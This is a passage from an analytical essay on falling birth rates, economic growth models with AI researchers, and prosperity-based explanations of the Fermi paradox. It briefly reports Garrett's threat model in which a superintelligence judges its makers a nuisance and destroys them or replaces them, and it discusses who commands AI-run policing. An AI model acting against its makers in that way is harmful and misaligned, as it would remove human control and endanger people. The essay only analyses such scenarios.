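| 1% | About 1.6 | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 2% | About 1.2 | 2.7 times today's | 1.6 times today's |

If the model's worst case, stagnation, came about, progress would stop but people would still be richer than they are now. The model treats everyone as a potential source of ideas, although only a small share of the world's people do research. Educating more people to do research could offset a falling population for a long time.

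In the second half of the model, parents decide how many children to have. They consider their love for a child but not the chance that the child will make a discovery that benefits everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by encouraging births, but Jones finds that it might wait too long. As the population falls, knowledge per person keeps rising and each new discovery adds less to welfare. Eventually even a government that once preferred growth would see too little benefit in encouraging more births.

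Jones presents this as a study of one force, not a forecast. He says several things could prevent the outcome, including much longer lives, selection for higher fertility and AI that produces ideas without people.

### When machines have the ideas

Adding AI to the model only requires replacing N with N + M, where M is the number of AI researchers, each assumed to be as good as a person. As N shrinks, M makes up a growing share of the total. If β is 3 and M grows by 6 percent a year, ideas and incomes eventually grow by 2 percent a year, whatever happens to the human population. If M stayed constant, growth would slow, but living standards would still rise without limit.

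Growth could also accelerate. At the same seminar, Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, described versions of such models in which fully automating research makes growth explode, because better technology speeds up the search for still better technology. The economist Philip Trammell noted there that when β is above zero, even robot researchers that copied and improved themselves would not bring infinite growth, though they could raise the growth rate once.

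Much would depend on whether AI could do every part of research. If a drug needs both a well-designed molecule and a five-year trial in human volunteers, a million AI chemists won't shorten the trial. Ben Jones considers the extreme case where output depends entirely on whichever task people and machines do worst. Any task that only humans could do would then make the number of people matter again.

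Expectations have changed quickly since the seminar. Rachael Ngai, an economist at the London School of Economics, thought then that AI would need a long time to replace human researchers. She cited, among other examples, software that identified people drinking coffee in videos with less than 10 percent precision. Six years later, Etingof and Gerovitch write that AI can produce a decent, and sometimes excellent, mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. Of the 268 mathematicians surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues, 227 named tasks for which they use AI, and several described it as a faster or stronger way to get results.

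Mathematics is unusually easy to automate because it needs no laboratory and computers can check many proofs, so its share of automated work is a poor guide to medicine or geology. But automated work in mathematics refutes the assumption behind the empty-planet result, that ideas come only from people. Falling births now look less likely to end economic growth than they did in 2020, and governments have less reason to want more children for the inventions those children might produce.

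### Numbers, ownership and the control of AI

Rulers have wanted large populations for their labour, taxes, soldiers and discoveries. If AI could supply all of these, human relevance would depend less on population size than on who owned and directed the machines.

Norway is a small-scale example. Its people make up less than 0.1 percent of humanity, but their oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, roughly 20 times what an equal split among all people would give them. Having more children would only divide the same fund among more Norwegians.

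Ownership depends on legal enforcement. Norway holds its shares because courts in New York and Tokyo recognise its ownership and, ultimately, because police would enforce their judgments. If machines did the policing, shareholders' rights would depend on whoever commanded the machines, or on the machines themselves if nobody did. A widely shared dividend could disappear quickly if its recipients had no say in how the machines were commanded. Control of AI therefore seems to matter more than population or formal ownership.

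Population size would still matter in some ways, because a larger population has more people who can understand what AI systems are doing and more who could take over if those systems failed. The young mathematicians' loss of motivation is worrying partly for this reason. If few people learn to follow difficult proofs, fewer will be able to tell whether a machine's reasoning on a more dangerous subject is sound. But this supervision needs thousands of capable people rather than billions, so a society that kept training them could maintain it through a long fall in births.

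People's bargaining power is also likely to be greatest before AI abundance arrives. Governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff, so citizens can demand shares in AI companies, limits on automated policing or a vote on how governments use AI. Later generations might want these protections just as much but have nothing to offer in exchange.

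## Whether prosperity could explain the absence of visible alien civilizations

Several writers have proposed that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations because wealth and clever machines made other intelligent species dwindle long ago. If they are right, the lack of visible civilizations is evidence that humanity may dwindle too.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any extraterrestrials. He never published the idea, and Michael Hart first set out the argument formally in 1975, according to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*.

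The Fermi paradox arises because the galaxy is much older than the time a technological species would need to spread through it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, estimate that this could take 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's main disk is about 10 billion years old. A civilization that began a billion years before ours could have spread slowly and still reached Earth before the dinosaurs.

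The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the puzzle into a warning. He listed nine stages between dead matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth. Nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have reached the ninth, so at least one stage must be much harder than it looks. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter. In symbols:

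visible civilizations = N × p(past) × p(future)

N is the number of stars, about 10²¹. The chance that a star produces a civilization like ours is p(past), and the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread visibly is p(future). The expected number of visible civilizations is N × p(past) × p(future), and since we see none, it can't be much more than one. If only one star in 10²¹ produces a civilization like ours, the filter is behind us and our prospects could be excellent. If one star in a billion does, there have been a trillion such civilizations, and almost all of them failed at something we have yet to face.

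For this reason Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing. Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* explains the reasoning. If life had started independently on Mars, it would have started twice in one solar system and so presumably millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life would then hardly be the difficult step, and the filter would more probably lie ahead of us. Martian microbes that shared an ancestor with life on Earth would be much weaker evidence, since one planet could have seeded the other.

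### Aliens who stay at home and play games

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that intelligent aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up. He starts from the fact that animals respond to cues that used to accompany reproductive success, such as sweet food or an attractive mate, rather than pursuing that success directly. Technology can supply the cues without the success. For example, soda is sweet but not nourishing, and watching *Friends* takes less effort than having real friends.

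Miller thinks these substitutes improve faster than minds can evolve resistance to them. He concludes that every technological species faces a "Great Temptation", and that most die out gradually as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

His evidence was that inventors around 1900 worked on cars, aeroplanes and vacuum cleaners, while the companies receiving the most patents in 2005 were mostly electronics firms. He took this as a move away from physical reality. That shift now looks like a poor guide to whether a species will leave its planet. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would carry an AI data centre into orbit, and it has plans for up to a million of them (Ivliev, 2026, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*). Few of these satellites may ever fly, but the demand for computing is giving people a reason to build in space. Hanson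 had predicted something similar, writing that even virtual-reality addicts would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster.

Miller's claim about births has more support. The smartphone studies suggest that screens can reduce childbearing, though their clearest results are for teenagers, many of whom didn't want a baby yet.

A related idea, the "emode" hypothesis, is that pleasure separates from procreation as a species advances. For most of human history, a strong interest in sex was enough to produce children, whether or not anyone wanted them. With contraception, births depend much more on whether people want children. But this separation should also strengthen selection for fertility, because wanting a large family still leads people to leave more descendants, while enjoying sex alone no longer does.

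*The intelligence paradox; will ET get the metabolic syndrome?* offers a more general version, in which stress gives rise to complex, intelligent life, which then removes that stress. Ibn Khaldun made a similar argument, but in his account a hardier group takes over when a comfortable dynasty declines. The newer theory can explain the absence of visible alien civilizations only if no such group appears.

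### Dougan's depopulation filter

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects any advanced species to meet four conditions: it sits at the top of its food chain and so needs few offspring, its technology keeps the young alive, it learns to prevent births, and its life becomes pleasant enough that raising young is no longer a priority.

The first two conditions explain small families but not a shrinking population. Lions and whales have few young, yet enough to replace themselves. Medicine reduces the births a species needs without reducing the number of young that grow up. Dougan's case therefore depends on contraception and comfort, which are also central to Miller's. Dougan describes his paper as the first to apply depopulation to alien civilizations, but Miller had described their gradual extinction twenty years earlier. Compact's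 *Only Religion Can Deliver a Star Trek Future* also calls population decline a Great Filter.

Dougan expects the world's total fertility rate to fall to 1.5 by 2100 and settle at about 1.35 in the 2200s. His model then gives these populations:

| Year | World population |
|---|---|
| 2084 | 10.3 billion |
| 2200 | 2 billion |
| 2549 | 10 million |
| 2700 | 1 million |
| 2851 | 100,000 |
| 3002 | 10,000 |
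| 3607 | 1 |

The later part of this is easy to check. At a fertility rate of 1.35, each generation is 1.35 / 2.1, or 0.64 times, the size of the last. The number of generations needed to fall from 10 million people to 10,000 is

k = log(1/1,000) / log(1.35/2.1) ≈ 15.6

The arithmetic is sound, since Dougan allows 453 years for that fall, or 29 years per generation, which is a reasonable average age for mothers.

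Other dates in his paper fit less well. He writes that the population will reach 1 billion by 2300 and about 10 million by 2500, but at the pace in the table, that hundredfold fall would take about 300 years, not 200. Counting back from the table, the population would reach 1 billion around 2247. The decline before 2200 also looks too fast, because fertility would still be above 1.35 for most of that time and populations shrink slowly at first. These mismatches arise partly because he uses the UN's late, high population peak but forecasts lower fertility than the UN does. They shift the dates by only decades, which hardly matters to an argument about the galaxy.

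### A constant rate for fifteen centuries

Whether fertility would stay at 1.35 matters more. Geruso and Spears (2026) lend Dougan some support in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. They find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen to a low level, it has not rebounded, and they think fertility is likely to stay low for a long time. They also stress that future birth rates are uncertain.

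This is a good reason to expect the world's population to fall, but the low rates it describes are mostly a few decades old. Dougan extends one rate until 3607, about 1,600 years from now. The conditions that keep births low would have to persist while humanity shrank from 10 billion people to a few villages, even though housing, schools and competition for jobs would presumably be very different by then.

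Dougan considers whether births might rise again as the population fell, because living standards might drop and parents would have less to give up. He dismisses this partly because machines would keep life comfortable, and partly because, he says, no advanced economy has ever reversed a fall in fertility. The second reason is wrong for annual rates, since the American rate climbed back to about replacement level between the mid-1970s and 2007.

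He also treats humanity as one population with one birth rate. Suppose instead that one person in a thousand belongs to groups that grow by 10% each generation, after allowing for people who leave, while everyone else follows his forecast. Starting from 10 billion people, the total would fall to about 54 million after 16 generations and then rise. Without those groups, it would be 8.5 million by then and still falling.

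Existing groups grow much faster than that. If the Amish grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year, about a quarter of their latest rate, they alone would outnumber the entire world population Dougan forecasts for 2549. Even if their population stayed at its current size, it would exceed his forecast for the world from around 2757. His forecast therefore requires the Amish, the Haredim and every similar group to adopt their neighbours' habits and never return to their own.

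### Machines that cease to operate

Dougan accepts that an advanced species would build AI, and asks why its machines haven't colonized the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, but remain tools that "cease to operate" once nobody is left to need them.

But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to keep working or to be detectable by astronomers. A solar-powered factory that could repair itself would keep running after its owners died unless somebody had arranged for it to stop.

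The argument is also circular. Dougan takes the empty sky as a sign that machines elsewhere never became conscious, which assumes that civilizations existed elsewhere to build them. If none existed, we can't infer anything about machines from the empty sky.

Another problem is that, on Dougan's own timetable, people would have centuries to launch machines to other stars before their numbers became very small. He expects 2 billion people to be alive in 2200 and 10 million in 2549. Ivliev roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from being able to run a self-extending industry in space with little human involvement. Dougan suggests that a declining species might lose the specialists it needs for such projects, but that is much less likely if AI can do their work.

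### One exception is enough

Prosperity would have to stop almost every civilization, and a rough calculation shows how nearly perfect it would need to be. Astronomers often use the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by how long a civilization remains detectable. With optimistic values, Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, gets

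number of civilizations now = 0.01 × average lifetime in years

If one new civilization had appeared in the galaxy every century for 10 billion years, there would have been 100 million of them. A filter that stopped 99 percent would leave a million, and one that stopped 99.9999 percent would still leave a hundred, any one of which could have filled the galaxy.

Prosperity might be only one of several hazards. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that advanced life is rare because the universe is dangerous in many ways, rather than because of one great obstacle. If prosperity stopped nine civilizations in ten, it would be a serious danger to us but would still explain very little of the absence of visible civilizations. Hanson makes this point about social explanations in general. They can account for a small part of the filter, but to account for most of it they would have to stop civilizations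 more reliably than anyone has given a reason to expect.

The same objection applies inside each civilization. In an earlier post, also titled *The Great Filter* (1996), Hanson responded to the suggestion that advanced beings would retreat into simulated worlds. He couldn't see why every member of every such society would lose interest in acquiring more matter and energy, and thought one exception would probably be enough.

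Selection would then favour the exceptions. Hanson points out that crabgrass, a common weed, spreads without any purpose. People can choose any purpose they like, but future populations will mostly descend from those whose purposes lead them to reproduce.

Miller agrees, which weakens his explanation. He expects some families to inherit enough self-control to resist the Great Temptation, and says Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists already resist it. He thinks they will inherit the Earth, and that similar aliens may have inherited "a few other planets". But those aliens could then have spread through space, so their absence still needs explaining. At most, his theory describes a delay, and even 10,000 years is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

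A civilization could escape selection if a government controlled everyone's reproduction. Hanson thought this would take a strong world government that regulated childbearing, economic growth and the spread of ideas. Advanced AI might make such control easier than it was when he wrote. A whole species could then stop expanding despite the variety among its members. But to explain the absence of visible civilizations, nearly every species would have to establish such a government, use it to prevent expansion, and never lose control.

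### AI as the filter

In a 2024 paper, Garrett attributes the absence of visible civilizations to AI itself rather than to the comfort it brings. He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so a civilization faces AI's dangers while it is still confined to one. Rival groups might let AI weapons escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide its makers were a nuisance. He suggests that technical civilizations therefore last only 100 to 200 years, which in his equation leaves one or two in the galaxy at any time. With so few, radio astronomers could easily have missed them.

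This would explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why nobody has settled the galaxy. Garrett concedes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that machines that replaced their makers should themselves be visible. AI would have to destroy its makers and then perish too, or stay at home, in almost all of the 100 million cases.

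A year later Garrett proposed a much more cheerful explanation. Civilizations may be common and long-lived, Garrett (2025) argues in *Blink and you'll miss it*, but use technology that we can detect for only a short time. In his model,

detectable time = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

K_min is the level of technology at which we could first detect a civilization, K_max is the level at which it moves on to something we can't detect, and α is its rate of progress. He assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two. If technology doubles every 25 years, we could detect the civilization for about 500 years. If it doubles every year, as it might with self-improving AI, we could detect the civilization for only about 20 years.

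Human radio use makes this somewhat plausible, since in less than 50 years a few powerful broadcasting masts gave way to billions of weak digital devices. The model is less able to explain the absence of large engineering, because a civilization that rebuilt its surroundings would leave traces long after it stopped using radio. Garrett himself recommends looking for waste heat from giant structures. Astronomers have checked about 100,000 galaxies for such heat and found none where a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

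### AI that spreads quietly

Ivliev thinks AI would make expansion more likely but harder to see. He is replying partly to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers would talk a civilization out of galactic empires, because the main reasons for building them are prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks the same advisers would recommend backups. His condition for sending them is

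p × V > c

Here p is the chance that a disaster destroys a civilization confined to one place, V is how much the civilization values its survival and its knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. The formula generously assumes that a backup would preserve everything of value. But c would be very small. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. A civilization that launched one a year could send probes to 10,000 nearby stars in 10,000 years, about as long as the journeys themselves would take.

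Prosperity could lower V in the formula, because comfortable people might care very little about what happens in 10,000 years. With costs this low, however, V would have to be close to zero for every group that could afford a probe, which is why Ivliev calls universal refusal a strong assumption. He concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever built a self-sustaining industry in space. The filter would then lie somewhere between dead matter and that stage, which humanity may reach within 200 years.

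He expects successful civilizations to send small machines that stay dormant most of the time and copy themselves only under strict limits. Hanson would expect such restraint to fail, because colonists who used more resources and multiplied faster would outnumber the careful ones. Which of them is right depends on whether AI could keep billions of distant machines following the original plan for millions of years. If it could, the lack of visible engineering in other galaxies would be only weak evidence that nobody is there, and a careful search of the Moon and the asteroids for old probes would be more informative.

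### Whether an empty sky needs explaining

All these proposals assume that we should have expected to see other civilizations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this expectation comes from treating rough guesses as known facts.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose a civilization arises around a star only if nine independent conditions are met, and our best guess is that each has a one in ten chance. The chance of meeting all nine is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. Now suppose each condition's chance is equally likely to be anything between zero and one in five. The average is still one in ten, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 percent, because several of the nine chances may be very small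 at once.

Nobody knows how easily life begins, and Sandberg and his colleagues argue that reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. When they put such wide ranges into the Drake equation, the mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before considering the lack of any sign of aliens, they estimate a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The highest figures are based on the fact that nobody has settled the galaxy, and the lowest on failed searches for signals.

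This weakens the prosperity filter more than any objection to Miller or Dougan does, because if there were never any aliens, we don't need prosperity to explain why we see none.

### What this implies for humanity

In the same calculation, seeing no alien civilizations lowers Sandberg and colleagues' median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence they use. It lowers their median estimate of how long civilizations last by at most half. Nearly all of the change falls on the first estimate because it was much more uncertain to begin with, so they conclude that the absence of visible civilizations is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

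They acknowledge that this conclusion is vulnerable because their main model assumes that at least one in a hundred intelligent species becomes detectable. Anyone with good independent reasons to believe in a social filter that stops nearly every species would have to allow for lower fractions, and the silence would then be stronger evidence about our future. The evidence from Earth doesn't provide such reasons, because low fertility is common here but not universal.

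Hanson explains why life might be hard to start even though it appeared early on Earth, which some people take as a sign that it begins easily. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will almost always fail, but in the rare cases when they succeed, the last three locks take about the same time on average, between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, we could only exist on a planet where every step needed to produce us happened in time, so we can learn little about how hard a step was from how quickly it happened.

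Hanson counted perhaps seven to nine such steps in our past. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes a rival view, in which complex life had to wait for Earth's environment to become suitable, not for a series of unlikely accidents. If that is right, less of the filter lies in the later stages of evolution, though the origin of life could still account for the whole filter.

A civilization can also be invisible without being extinct. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that exponential growth destroys the civilizations that attempt it, so any survivors grow slowly or not at all. On this view, falling birth rates might help a species last. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) revisits a 1975 forecast that growth would soon cause catastrophe, and finds that slower growth in population and energy use has since averted or delayed it. Wong and Bartlett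 similarly theorize that nearly all civilizations either collapse or settle for minimal growth. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* objects that Wong and Bartlett underestimate the chance of continued progress.

The more realistic danger from low births is indirect. *Depopulation and longtermism* argues that a much smaller humanity could succumb to a threat that a larger one would survive. A pandemic that killed all but one person in a million would leave about 8,000 people today but only ten in Dougan's world of 2549. This risk doesn't depend on what happened to aliens, and people could reduce it without restoring today's population, for example by keeping settlements far apart.

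Finding life that arose independently on Mars or elsewhere in the solar system would change this assessment more than any other discovery. Sandberg and his colleagues calculate that their reassuring conclusion could fail if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than a factor of 10 million. Such a discovery would remove much of that uncertainty and make a filter ahead of us more likely, but we still wouldn't know whether comfort is a greater danger than war, disease or AI.
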